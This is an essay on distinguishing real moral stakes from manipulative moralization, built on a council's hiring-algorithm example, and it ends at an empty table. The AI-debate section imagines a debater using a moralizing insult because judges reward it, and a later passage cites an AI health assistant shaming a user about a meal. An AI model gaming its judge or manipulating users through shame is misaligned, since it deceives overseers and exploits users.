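# Telling real moral stakes from manipulative moralization of a practical question

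## What it means to moralize a practical question

To moralize a question is to start treating it, or to get others to treat it, as a question of right and wrong. People do this to ordinary matters such as eating meat, smoking, holiday customs, and buying software. Psychologists study how it happens, and philosophers mostly study how it goes wrong. Speakers who turn a dispute about money or methods into one about conscience have sometimes noticed something everyone else missed and sometimes only made the dispute harder to settle, and the two cases can sound alike.

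Suppose a city council is deciding whether to adopt a hiring algorithm that sorts job applications and rejects some before any person reads them. A budget officer says the program costs too much. A statistician presents figures indicating that it rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. A vendor who sells a rival product says only people without a conscience could support the algorithm.

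The council faces a practical question, meaning a question about what to do that the parties could settle by weighing costs, effects and preferences. The budget officer treats it that way. But a practical question can also have moral stakes, which are moral reasons that favour some of the available options over others. "Applicants deserve respect" is a moral reason, but it doesn't help the council choose if every option respects applicants equally. If the statistician's figures are sound, and if it is wrong to give equally qualified people unequal chances because of their sex, then there is a moral reason against this program. Both conditions need support. The same reason may also count against the alternatives, since the rival product and the clerks who now sort the applications could have the same fault.

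The vendor plainly moralizes the question. The statistician may be doing so as well, even if she never says "unfair" and only puts two rejection rates on a screen, because her listeners can supply the moral premise. Moral framing means presenting an option in terms of harm, fairness, liberty or a similar value instead of cost or feasibility. She could use the same two numbers to say that the program treats women unfairly, or that it throws away good candidates and invites lawsuits. Researchers have tested moral and practical framings of hiring algorithms in experiments. Whether the choice has moral stakes depends on the program and the applicants, not on how someone frames it.

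The vendor profits if the council says no, so his speech may also be a pretext, a reason someone gives in public that is not his reason for acting. It is a pretext if he cares about the sale and not at all about conscience. His interest makes that more likely but doesn't prove it, since people sometimes go into business because they think the existing products are bad. A pretext can also be true. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Vaccarezza and Zuolo, 2025) makes a similar point about hypocrites, who condemn in others what they overlook in themselves but may still judge those others correctly. The paper also separates moralism from moral grandstanding, the use of moral talk for self-promotion, because a person can do either without the other. So learning why the vendor spoke would not tell the council whether the program is unjust. It might give the council grounds to accuse him of manipulative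 moralization, which is moralization that influences people by a faulty route, such as deception, pressure or disregard for whether the moral claim is true. Theories of manipulation differ on what makes a route faulty.

### A neutral word and a reproach

In psychology, "moralization" is a neutral term. *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (Rozin, Markwith and Stoess, 1997) introduced it for the process by which morally neutral objects or activities acquire moral qualities, in one person's life or in a whole culture. According to the paper, this process turns preferences into values. Values last longer than preferences, are more central to a person's sense of self, and pass more readily from parents to children. Unlike preferences, they also receive support from governments and other institutions. The paper calls the reverse process "amoralization" and gives American attitudes to divorce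 and marijuana as examples. "De-moralization", when it means reducing how much people see a question as moral, refers to the same process.

Vegetarians made a good test case because people avoid meat for such different reasons. In 1987 the researchers collected questionnaires from people around the University of Pennsylvania who avoided meat or were reluctant to eat it. They then compared 36 who had begun for moral or ecological reasons with 26 who had begun for their health. The moral group rejected a wider range of animal foods, scoring 23.8 against 19.9 on a scale from 9 to 27, and found meat more disgusting. It also agreed more strongly with reasons for avoiding meat that had nothing to do with morals, ecology or health, though this difference was smaller. Contrary to prediction, the two groups liked the taste, smell and look of meat about equally. The participants were volunteers who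 answered at a single point in time, so the comparison cannot establish that starting for moral reasons caused the other differences. But it suggests how moralization might look in the council chamber. A councillor who comes to think the program wrong may soon also find it overpriced and badly designed, and may sincerely believe that these judgments are independent.

The clearest current case for Rozin and colleagues was smoking in the United States. Americans had once regarded it as a personal taste, but evidence that smoke harms bystanders gave them a reason to regard it as wrong. Rozin and colleagues also mention slavery, and hardly anyone would now say that the public should have kept treating it as a matter of costs and preferences. But good reasons are not the only cause of moralization. Rozin's later paper, *The Process of Moralization*, lists several conditions that seem to promote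 it, including harm to children and an association with stigmatized groups. Harm to children is a moral reason to oppose a practice, but the low standing of the people who engage in it is no reason to. If both can lead a public to moralize a practice, then the fact that it has done so is weak evidence that it was right to.

The term had other uses before Rozin. *Towards a functional action-based account of Moralization* (Rhee, 2023) reprints a 2019 review by Rhee, Chelsea Schein and Brock Bastian, which traces the word to the philosopher John Dewey and to the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who used it to describe a person's progress through stages of moral reasoning. The review calls Rozin's approach "descriptive and value-neutral" but finds that researchers who cited his definition often did not keep to it. Rozin required a neutral starting point, whereas many studies recorded people who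 already saw an issue as somewhat moral and came to see it as more so. The review therefore proposes a wider definition that counts any increase in the moral relevance people attach to an issue, action or entity. It calls the step from no moral significance to some "moral recognition" and any increase from there "moral amplification". A councillor would show recognition if she had thought only about the price until she saw the statistician's figures, and amplification if she already thought the program a little unfair and left the meeting thinking it monstrous. Most of the evidence in the review concerns amplification.

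Psychologists often track such changes through moral conviction, a person's sense that an attitude rests on core beliefs about right and wrong, which they usually measure by asking. D'Amore, van Zomeren and Koudenburg (2021), in *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts*, asked Dutch adults how far their position on Zwarte Piet, the black-faced helper of Saint Nicholas, reflected their core moral beliefs. In the first experiment, the participants all opposed changing the figure, and they answered the question before and after reading an invented news report about activists who wanted it changed. In one version the activists planned a harmonious public debate, and in the other they planned intimidation and, if necessary, violence. The activists' goal and their argument about racism were the same in both, so the reports did not differ on the point in dispute, whether a black-faced figure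 is racist. Across three experiments with 823 people, the results supported the hypothesis that signs of intended harm lead people to moralize their own position, through anger, contempt and disgust. Moral conviction can therefore rise in response to how opponents behave, and a high score shows how strongly someone holds a view as moral but not whether the issue deserves to be treated that way.

Outside psychology, *moralize* is mostly used as a complaint. Merriam-Webster labels the intransitive verb, to express opinions about moral behaviour, "usually disapproving", and the Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary uses the same label in its entry. Merriam-Webster also lists a transitive verb, to give something a moral quality, without that label. Rozin's sense is close to the transitive one, so a psychologist can note that the vendor has moralized the purchase without criticizing him, whereas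 a councillor who says the vendor "is moralizing" is criticizing him.

Philosophers call this fault moralism, which means bringing in moral considerations where they do not belong or giving them too much weight. Julia Driver, in *Moralism* (2005), defines it as the illicit use of moral considerations and distinguishes three varieties: moral absolutism, excessive demands, and presenting non-moral considerations as moral ones. People who complain that someone has moralized a practical question usually mean the last. According to *The Problem with Moralism*, unwarranted moral criticism also weakens the force of legitimate moral criticism. If the vendor's accusation is empty, the council may start to dismiss the statistician's figures as empty moralizing too.

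The opposite fault is failing to judge morally where one should. Vaccarezza and Zuolo pair each kind of moralism with such a failure, and Rhee, Schein and Bastian point to research on "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing the ethical side of a decision. Attention to money can cause this. A council that discussed only the budget could overlook a wrong without anyone arguing that it was acceptable.

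### Who could tell

The council meeting raises two questions. The first is when it is accurate or useful to treat a practical question as a moral one. It can be one without the other. The statistician might be right about the injustice, but putting it in moral terms could provoke a quarrel that leaves the old screening in place for another five years. A false accusation might also rally people to a change that turns out well.

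The second question is who could tell real moral concerns from moralizing. A council chair might want a rule that admits the statistician's speech and excludes the vendor's, and a website might want a text classifier (a program that labels pieces of writing) to do the same for thousands of comments a day. But "moralism" is a term of criticism, and Vaccarezza and Zuolo observe that how people use it in argument depends largely on their own moral commitments. Someone who regards a gap in rejection rates as a technical defect to fix in the next version will think the statistician is moralizing, while someone who regards it as discrimination will think she is stating the issue. If the chair's rule already contains one of these views, it assumes the point in dispute.

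The same difficulty arises when AI systems argue. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a judge, who decides which side is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Both systems receive a question and state their answers (in the original version they choose their own, and may choose the same one). They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge picks a winner. Each system learns to maximize its own chance of winning. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single line of objections until it reaches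 a claim that the judge can assess. The method depends on a hypothesis, stated explicitly in the paper, that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

Researchers can test that hypothesis most easily when they know the correct answers. Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge program, which saw only six of them. Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9%, from 59.4% with six random pixels. Irving and colleagues could calculate both figures because every picture had a correct label. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) presents a formal model of the procedure and defines a debate's error as the distance between its outcome and the true answer. Human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had limited access to the source text, but their answers could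 still be checked against it. They gave probabilities so that they could report low confidence when a debate had not helped them.

If two AI debaters argue the council's question, the judge has no answer key. This use is plausible, since one of the sample questions in the 2018 paper is "Should we interview Eve?", with a résumé attached. The judge can check the rejection rates if the data are available, but she cannot look up whether the gap makes the purchase wrong. Suppose one debater says the program's supporters have no conscience, because judges have tended to reward that sort of line, and the other objects that this is mere moralizing. The objection is fair if the choice has no serious moral stakes and much weaker if it does, but the judge has to determine those stakes as part of deciding the question.

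Irving and colleagues anticipated some of this. They granted that a person could easily trust debate to tell cats from dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions, and they worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They suggested trying debate on questions of fairness and bias where people's unaided answers tend to be biased, and measuring whether longer debates reduce the bias. This is feasible for some biases. If a judge would interview a man but turn down a woman with the same résumé, the judge's two answers are enough to show the bias. But to test debate on how much weight the council should give to the statistician's gap, the experimenters would first have to decide for themselves which answers to count as biased.

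## When a practical question has moral stakes

Deciding whether a gap in rejection rates gives the council a moral reason requires a view about what makes a reason moral instead of legal, financial or a matter of taste. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly tried to define morality by its content, by the form of moral judgments, or by its function in society. None of these approaches gives the council chair a quick test, but understanding why helps her.

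### What makes a reason moral

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* separates two senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a group or a person actually accepts. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under certain conditions. A man who grew up believing that adult men must never wear shorts has a moral belief in the descriptive sense, though the belief is presumably mistaken. The statistician's point is normative because she is suggesting that the program really is unfair, whether or not the town disapproves of unequal rejection rates. Psychologists, including those who study moral conviction, nearly always measure morality in the descriptive sense.

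Moral questions could be defined by their content, most obviously harm, fairness and rights, which the hiring program plainly involves. But this definition leaves out some moral judgments. The encyclopedia takes up an argument by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who observes that many people condemn cannibalism and flag-burning as morally wrong even when nobody is harmed. They may be mistaken, but they are still making moral judgments. One could answer that such people do see a harm. Royzman et al. (2011) cite an earlier study in which considerations of harm, broadly construed, best predicted how far people moralized spitting at a dinner table and incest between siblings, two standard examples of harmless offences. This answer keeps the link between morality and harm, but it makes "harm" about as disputed as "wrong". The definition also includes too much. A firm that loses the contract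 is harmed, and so is the taxpayer who pays for it, but few people think this makes every purchase a moral question.

The second approach looks at form. Wong's *Morality, Definition of* lists the formal features that people have attributed to morality: moral judgments prescribe conduct, apply universally, override other considerations, don't depend on anyone's authority, and concern objective facts. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his followers built an experimental method around some of these. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) describes how the experimenter tells a participant about someone who breaks a rule, for instance by pulling another child's hair or talking in class out of turn, and then asks how serious the act is, whether it would be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it, whether it is wrong everywhere,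 and why. The answers, from children as young as three and a half and adults of many nationalities, fell into two clusters. Participants judged acts like hair-pulling to be serious and wrong everywhere, whatever the teacher says, because someone gets hurt. They judged acts like talking out of turn to be less serious, and acceptable where the authorities allow them.

A council chair could use the method by asking each councillor, "Suppose the law expressly allowed a gap like this one. Would you still object?" A yes would mark the objection as moral, and she could ask the question without taking a side.

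Kelly and colleagues give reasons to distrust the answer. They noticed that this research used only playground offences as its harmful acts, even when the participants were psychopathic murderers in prison, so they ran a short online survey with 1,635 adult volunteers. Each volunteer read two versions of one scenario and said whether the act in it was OK. In one scenario, a sergeant physically abuses trainee commandos during mock interrogations. Only 9% of participants called this OK when the Pentagon and his superiors had forbidden it, compared with 58% when they had not. For a teacher who spanks a disruptive pupil, the figures were 5% and 44%. Even for hair-pulling, acceptance rose from 4% to 14%. Many participants evidently let a law or an order settle whether a harmful act was acceptable. Kelly and colleagues also review studies in which breaches of convention drew responses typical of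 moral wrongs. Children in traditional Arab villages in Israel, for example, gave most of these responses when asked about mixed-sex bathing or calling a teacher by his first name.

The survey is better evidence against a quick test than against the distinction. A sergeant who ignores his orders adds disobedience to the abuse, which could account for part of the difference. Some participants may also have thought that realistic training justified the abuse, in which case they wouldn't have seen the permitted version as wrong. The order in which people read the two versions made a significant difference in most scenarios, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unclear how to interpret this. The argument continued after 2007 with *On the Morality of Harm*, in which Stich, Fessler and Kelly answer criticisms by Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza. For the chair, the survey's results mean that a councillor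 who would drop her objection if the law allowed the gap may still be objecting to a real injustice, and that someone who would object to first names under any law may not be.

Overridingness would be a worse test. If a reason counts as moral only when it outweighs every other kind of reason, then anyone who calls a question moral is already claiming that their reasons outweigh all others. That can't be right, because some moral reasons are slight. A council may have some moral reason to thank each of nine thousand applicants by hand, but the cost is a good reason not to. The encyclopedia mentions a related view held by the philosopher R. M. Hare, that a person's morality is whatever matters most to that person. On that view, rules about purity or custom can be moral rules, and they can outrank preventing harm.

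The third approach defines morality by its social role. The psychologist Joshua Greene describes it as a set of adaptations that let otherwise selfish individuals get the benefits of cooperation, and Jonathan Haidt's definition is similar. The encyclopedia raises two difficulties. First, many obviously non-moral judgments also help societies run. The council's purchasing rules, for example, help people cooperate, but nobody takes them for a moral code. Second, some actual moralities are dysfunctional and don't help at all. The encyclopedia also suggests that theorists who define morality this way often describe the function they think it ought to serve.

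Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, says it is unresolved where the moral begins and ends. The council doesn't need an answer, because unfair treatment of job applicants is a moral matter on any of these accounts, as are most of the reasons people bring into practical disputes. The hard part is usually deciding whether anything unfair is happening and how much it matters compared with everything else.

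### Is any question purely practical?

A councillor might object to the whole exercise. Why look for the point at which a practical question acquires moral stakes, if every question has them from the start? The argument for this runs:

1. Every choice affects someone.
2. Whatever affects someone is open to moral assessment.
3. So every choice is open to moral assessment.
4. A question is purely practical only if the choice it concerns is not open to moral assessment.
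5. So no question is purely practical.

If this works, nobody could fault the vendor for bringing morality into the meeting, since it was there already.

The first two premises are each plausible, but perhaps not together. Raz's *Human Morality*, a review of Samuel Scheffler's book of the same name, gives a sip of coffee as an example of a trivial action. If the drinker counts as someone affected by the sip, the second premise implies that what people do to themselves is open to moral assessment, and Raz observes that some would deny that anyone has moral duties to themselves. If the drinker doesn't count, the first premise looks false, unless one includes remote effects, such as those on coffee growers.

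A defender can assert the third step directly, without appealing to effects. Scheffler (1992) holds a view of this kind, arguing that morality is pervasive. Raz agrees, and states the view as the claim that no voluntary human action is in principle resistant to moral assessment. Even if they are right, the fourth step fails, because a choice can be open to moral assessment without there being a moral reason on either side. In the case of the sip, drinking and not drinking are both permissible, so the drinker can decide by thirst.

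Scheffler distinguishes the scope of morality from its authority. Moral considerations could bear on every action without always overriding other considerations, and he leaves open whether the final moral verdict on an action can ever be overridden. *Is Every Action Morally Significant?* explores the bolder thesis that every human action is morally significant, and adds that its truth would not settle how demanding moral considerations are.

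Scheffler also denies that people must have moral thoughts whenever they act. This was his answer to Bernard Williams, who worried that a man saving his wife from danger would have to be moved partly by the thought that saving one's wife is permissible. According to Scheffler, the man acts well enough if he would not have saved her had he believed it was wrong, and if he would have held back had he noticed a consideration against it, unless he found good reason to discount it. The budget officer can meet the same standard while speaking only of money. But it would count against him if he carried on as though the statistician had never shown her figures, because he would then be ignoring a moral consideration, not just leaving it unspoken.

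The pervasiveness argument has more force for utilitarians. Raz conjectures that worries about demanding moralities arose in response to utilitarianism because it gave the interests of every sentient being direct weight in deciding what is right. On such a view, the council could nearly always spend its money better elsewhere, and a cost overrun means somebody loses a visit from a home carer. So the budget officer may be talking about moral stakes without knowing it. This seems hard to dismiss, but the moral reasons would differ enormously in size, and many would be too small, or too hard to trace, to justify accusing anyone. Driver's *Moralism* notes that some critics regard consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, as itself moralistic, and defends it against one version of the charge.

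### Three conditions for an accurate label

One can set conditions for calling a practical question moral rather than look for questions to which morality is irrelevant. The label is accurate if a moral reason is valid, favors some of the available options over others, and carries about as much weight as the speaker claims. The first two conditions determine whether the question has moral stakes, and the third whether the speaker represents their weight accurately.

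A moral reason can fail because of its facts or its principle. A statistician might object that a selection process is unfair because it rejects equally qualified applicants from different groups at different rates. Her sample may be too small, or she may measure qualifications poorly. Even if her figures are sound, a listener may reject her principle and hold that a difference in rejection rates wrongs no one unless someone intended it.

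People can easily overlook whether the moral reason favours one option over the other. Suppose the program rejects 60 of every 100 qualified women and 50 of every 100 equally qualified men. If the clerks who now do the sorting reject 58 of the women and 50 of the men, keeping them would spare two qualified women in a hundred, not the ten suggested by the program's gap between women and men. If the clerks reject 65 of the women, the statistician's own figures favour the program. The moral stakes of the choice depend on the difference between the options, so a speaker who describes only one option hasn't yet shown what those stakes are.

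Limiting the condition to options "on the table" is a problem because someone decides which options those are. If the council considers only two programs, each with a ten-point gap, unfairness gives no reason to prefer either one. The statistician would still be right to ask why nobody has proposed correcting the program's cut-off scores or hiring more clerks. A chair could avoid moral objections by choosing options that all have the same fault. So the condition has to cover options that the council could reasonably add, and people will disagree about which those are.

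Weight is the vaguest of the three because nobody has a scale for it, but rough comparisons are still possible. A speaker who treats two extra rejections in a hundred as equal to a ban on hiring women overstates the stakes, while one who calls such a ban trivial understates them.

The three speeches differ on these conditions. The budget officer applies no moral label, so the question is whether leaving it off is accurate. If the gap is an error in the data, or if every alternative shares it, he may have told the council all it needs to hear. If the gap is real and the clerks do better, his claim about the price is still true, but he misleads the council if he presents the price as the only issue.

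Few councillors would reject the statistician's principle that equally qualified people should have equal chances whatever their sex, though some might doubt that her statistic shows a violation of it. She can hardly have exaggerated how much the issue matters, since she only put two numbers on a screen. But her case is incomplete because she hasn't shown that the alternatives are better. The chair can ask her for the rejection rates of the clerks and the rival product, a factual request that people on both sides can accept.

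The vendor fails on weight even if the program is unjust. He says only people without a conscience could support it, but a councillor with a conscience might support it because she distrusts the sample or thinks the clerks are worse. He gives no reasons and no figures for the product he sells. He also assumes that the program is wrong, and he may be right. The chair has grounds to disregard his insult, but so far has no grounds to dismiss the possibility that the program is wrong.

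A moral judgment can also be accurate and still count as moralism. Vaccarezza and Zuolo include cases where someone judges others without the standing to do so, a fault they call arrogance. Their example is a complete stranger who learns some facts about your private life and emails you about your failings as a spouse. The stranger could be right about the marriage, and his moral claim would then meet all three conditions, but he would still lack the standing to judge you.

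### Overstating the stakes

Vaccarezza and Zuolo use "absolutism" to mean applying moral principles where taste, manners or some other source of reasons is more relevant. This is the kind of moralism closest to the complaint that someone has moralized a practical question. They trace the idea partly to the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who calls it "moralism of scope" and describes it as "seeing things as moral issues that aren't, and thereby overmoralizing the universe". A councillor who thinks it immoral to buy software with an ugly interface makes this mistake. A German handbook entry, *Moralismus* (2023), quotes a summary by Driver, "The imposition of excessive values or the excessive imposition of values", which also covers real values that a speaker pushes too far.

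Alfred Archer's view, in *The Problem with Moralism*, is that moralists have an inflated sense of how far moral criticism is appropriate. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why You Should Love/Hate Moralists* (2019) lists the four errors that he attributes to them:

- They demand heroic or generous acts as if these were duties.
- They demand a particular choice where the options are morally neutral, such as flavours of ice cream.
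- They blame people who have a good excuse, such as a man who broke a promise because he was seriously ill.
- They blame people far too harshly for small wrongs, for example by calling for a long prison sentence for jaywalking.

The second error violates the first or second condition, since no moral reason favours one flavour over another. The first and the last are mistakes about weight. It might be admirable for the council to have three people read every application, but a speaker who calls anything less a disgrace treats a good deed as a duty. Blaming someone who has an excuse is instead a mistake about how to treat a person after the fact, and a speaker could make it even after describing the choice itself correctly.

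Archer argues that unwarranted criticism weakens legitimate criticism, and the blog compares this argument to the story of the boy who cried wolf. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how listeners behave. If they could easily tell a vendor from a statistician, the vendor's exaggerations would not harm the statistician.

The same post raises a harder problem, which is how people can tell whether the moralist or the listener has misjudged the stakes when a demand seems excessive. The post suggests that most of the great reform movements, including the campaigns against slavery and for women's rights, at first seemed to be making too much of things, but it doesn't document this. Even if this is true, people remember the reformers who turned out to be right. In the eighteenth century the Swiss physician Samuel-Auguste Tissot blamed masturbation for a long list of illnesses, and generations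 of moralists after him warned the young against it. Their cause has not been vindicated as abolition was. So if a moral claim seems excessive to the people who first hear it, that is weak evidence that it is excessive, and equally weak evidence that history will vindicate it.

*On moralism* (2005) concludes that the distinction between moralism and morality can be sustained, based on broad moral injunctions to think generously of others and sternly of ourselves. This is good advice for the vendor, but it helps the statistician less, because being generous about the program would not help the rejected applicants.

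### Understating the stakes

Vaccarezza and Zuolo count the lenient judge, who is ready to accept any excuse, among the failures opposite to moralism. Psychologists have studied how people become this lenient towards themselves. Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people keep their own moral standards from applying to what they do. They give the act a harmless name, compare it with something worse, pass responsibility upwards or spread it around, play down the consequences, or think of the victims as less than human or as having brought it on themselves. In an experiment Bandura and two colleagues published in 1975, students set the strength of what they believed were electric shocks for groups of strangers, and chose stronger shocks for people they had overheard someone describe as animalistic.

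These manoeuvres roughly match the three conditions. A harmless name hides the fact that a moral reason applies. "The software makes the decision, we only buy it" suggests that the council's choice makes no difference. A comparison with something worse makes the reason seem less important. Bandura's list also includes moral justification, in which people describe a harmful act as serving a worthy cause. So moral language can also hide a wrong, and a speaker may overstate one set of stakes to understate another.

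Technical language can reveal moral stakes as well as hide them. Suppose the budget officer's memo says that the program "optimizes candidate throughput, with some variance across segments", while the statistician says that it rejects 60% of qualified women and 50% of equally qualified men. Neither description contains a moral word, but only the statistician's lets a listener work out that people are losing a chance at a job. A rough check for euphemism is to ask whether a listener can still find out from the description what happens to whom. The budget officer may not have meant to deceive anyone, since people who write about segments all day may stop thinking of them as people.

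### The slave trade as commerce

A historical case can show how these errors look to the people making them. Late in 1781 the crew of the *Zong*, a British slave ship, threw about 130 living Africans into the sea over several days, saying that the ship was running out of water. The owners, a syndicate of Liverpool merchants, claimed on their insurance for the loss at £30 a head. In 1783 a jury found in their favour. The insurers asked for a new trial, and at the hearing the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Mansfield, said that the case was very shocking, but that the jury had treated it as if the crew had thrown horses overboard. The court allowed a new trial, partly because of evidence that rain had fallen before the last of the killings. The abolitionist Granville Sharp tried and failed to have the crew prosecuted for murder.

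The dispute between the owners and insurers was a practical one about who should bear a loss under a contract. It also had grave moral stakes. The killing was wrong, and the choice of verdict mattered morally because a verdict for the owners made it profitable to drown people. The word "cargo" hid these stakes, since someone who read only that the ship had lost part of its cargo through necessity would not have learned that anyone had died.

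Parliament debated the trade itself over the following two decades, and many of its defenders presented their case as practical. They said that the trade employed ships and trained seamen for the navy, that planters had invested in the colonies with Parliament's encouragement, and that the French would take over the trade if Britain gave it up. These points were in effect answers to the moral question. If the French would carry the same people, abolition would spare nobody, and the moral reason would not favor either option. Defenders who warned that the colonies would face ruin were implying that this harm outweighed the moral reason. Some went further and claimed that the captives would otherwise have died in Africa, which would mean the trade helped them. Anyone who called the question merely commercial was relying on claims like these, usually without having to defend them.

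The abolitionists answered partly with practical arguments of their own. Thomas Clarkson collected ships' muster rolls to show that the trade killed British sailors at a high rate instead of training them. He and his allies also circulated a technical drawing of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed how more than 400 people would fit on its decks, which made the conditions hard to hide behind euphemisms. The House of Commons nonetheless rejected William Wilberforce's bill in 1791, by 163 votes to 88, and Britain did not abolish the trade until 1807.

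To a Liverpool merchant, the abolitionists must have looked like the sort of moralists Archer describes, treating an ordinary business as a crime and blaming respectable men out of all proportion. On the three conditions, their main claim was accurate, but that doesn't make everything they said accurate. In a 1791 pamphlet, William Fox urged the British to give up West Indian sugar. He calculated that a family using five pounds a week would prevent the slavery or murder of one person by abstaining for 21 months, or about one person for every 450 pounds. There was a moral reason to give up sugar, and it distinguished buying from not buying. But Fox's figure may be wrong, because it assumes that traders would have bought fewer people in exact proportion to the fall in British sugar purchases, and planters could have sold some of the sugar elsewhere.

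The question looked practical to merchants, underwriters and many members of Parliament, but not to all their contemporaries, who included the enslaved people in the ships' holds. Quakers in Pennsylvania had protested against slavery in 1688, and British Quakers petitioned Parliament against the trade in 1783. Opinion is now nearly uniform. In the survey by Kelly and colleagues, 11% of the participants who read about slavery said it was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7% said so of the American South. Kelly and colleagues call that difference dramatic, but about nine in ten condemned slavery in each setting.

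An honest merchant who tried to apply the three conditions in 1789 might still have reached the wrong answer, because he could have believed that Africans were property and that no moral reason held. But he would at least have had to state his assumptions. He could have checked some of them, such as how many sailors died and what the French were likely to do, but no muster roll could have settled whether the captives had the same claim as he did not to become someone's property.

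## When a moral appeal is manipulative

A speaker can describe the moral stakes of a choice accurately and still manipulate the people making it. Suppose the vendor takes an undecided councillor aside before the vote and appeals to his guilt by telling him, "Every woman this program turns away will be on your conscience." The vendor then asks what sort of father would vote for such a thing, which appeals to shame because it concerns the councillor's character as well as his vote. Finally, the vendor mentions that the voters will hear who sided against women, which threatens the councillor with being seen as immoral.

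Most people would suspect manipulation here, but philosophers disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most theories under bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. It also covers views that define manipulation by the manipulator's state of mind, such as indifference to reasons. Its everyday examples include guilt trips and peer pressure. But according to the entry, making someone feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulation if the plan is seriously immoral. So whether the vendor's first remark is manipulative may depend on whether the program is unjust, which is what the council is trying to decide.

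### Four accounts of manipulation

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, questions what may be the dominant view, that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert the rational capacities of the people they influence. Taken literally, this view covers very little. Subliminal advertising would count as manipulation if it worked as people imagine, but the vendor's remarks would not, because the councillor hears them and can think them over.

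Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose that manipulation is hidden influence, which its target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, replies that they need to specify what is hidden, which could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the way someone produced the message. The councillor may know all of these and still feel guilty, since people who are being guilt-tripped usually know what the other person wants. Another option is to count every non-rational influence as manipulative, but that would include both the vendor and a statistician who asks the councillors to imagine being turned down for a job they could do well. If some emotions are reasonable responses, a defender of this account has to say which ones, which was the original problem.

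Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance to the choice. Philosophers call this a trickery account, and it fits guilt well. Suppose the program rejects 60 of every 100 qualified women and the clerks reject 58. A councillor who feels guilty about all 60 feels too much guilt, because his vote makes a difference to only two of them. Shame would be appropriate only if voting yes showed something bad about him, and it wouldn't if he voted yes because he honestly doubted the statistician's sample.

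The threat about the voters is harder for Noggle's account because it may be true. His remark about attention might cover it, since a councillor worrying about his seat isn't thinking about the applicants.

Trickery theorists also disagree about whose standard counts. Noggle, in 1996, and Claudia Mills hold that manipulators try to induce a state that they themselves regard as faulty. Jason Hanna holds that the state must actually be faulty. A zealot might try to make the councillor sick with guilt over two applicants in a hundred, sincerely believing that the councillor ought to feel that way. This would be manipulation by Hanna's standard but not by Noggle's.

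A third account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient isn't convinced he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. The threat about the voters works the same way, and so do guilt and shame if unpleasant feelings count as penalties. But people also use disapproval to discourage real wrongdoing. Councillors who told a colleague they would despise him for taking a bribe would be putting pressure on him, but few people would call that manipulation.

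In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to unify trickery and pressure by arguing that all manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Pressure does so, he argues, when the target gives in against his own better judgment. On this view, the vendor has manipulated a councillor who still thinks the program is best but votes no to end the unpleasantness. It remains open whether all manipulative pressure works this way.

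Klenk's own account, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, concerns why the manipulator chooses a particular means of influence. He argues that manipulators are negligent about whether it reveals reasons to the other person. He used to call this carelessness, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he switched to "indifference" because "careless" suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care. Gorin has similarly proposed that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", but Klenk's manipulator may simply not care whether the influence tracks reasons.

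One of Klenk's examples is an AI health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and says, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." On the indifference account, the assistant manipulates the user if it uses shame only because shame changes what people order, and not because it draws attention to a reason, such as the user's diabetes. Likewise, the vendor manipulates the councillor if he talks about conscience only because that works on fathers, even if the councillor ought to feel guilty. But on this account, a bully who humiliates the councillor in the sincere belief that this will open his eyes to an injustice is not manipulating him. That is hard to accept, so some manipulation probably doesn't involve indifference. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen doubt that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions could cover every case.

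What the council would have to find out depends on which account it uses. On Hanna's standard, it must know how much guilt the vote deserves, and so must already know the moral stakes. On Noggle's 1996 standard and the indifference account, it must know what was going on in the vendor's mind. To test for hidden influence or pressure, it would look mainly at the councillor, and ask what he noticed and what he stood to lose by voting yes.

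Whether the vendor acted wrongly is still an open question, because few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong all things considered. The encyclopedia gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb. Patricia Greenspan notes that people often recommend manipulation to those who cannot pursue their goals openly, particularly women. A clerk's daughter who has no vote and shames a councillor into reading the figures may be manipulating him for a good enough reason.

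### Accurate claims, dishonest uses

People often ask whether a moral concern is "genuine", but the word can mean that the moral stakes are real or that the speaker is sincere. Suppose someone tells the council on four occasions, "Buying this program would be unfair to women." The program rejects 60 of every 100 qualified women and 50 of every 100 equally qualified men. Without the program, the clerks would also reject 50 of the men. The program would reject nine more women per hundred than the clerks if the clerks reject 51, but five fewer if they reject 65. For simplicity, assume that a larger gap between the rejection rates for women and men is a serious moral reason against an option.

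| | Honest use | Manipulative use |
|---|---|---|
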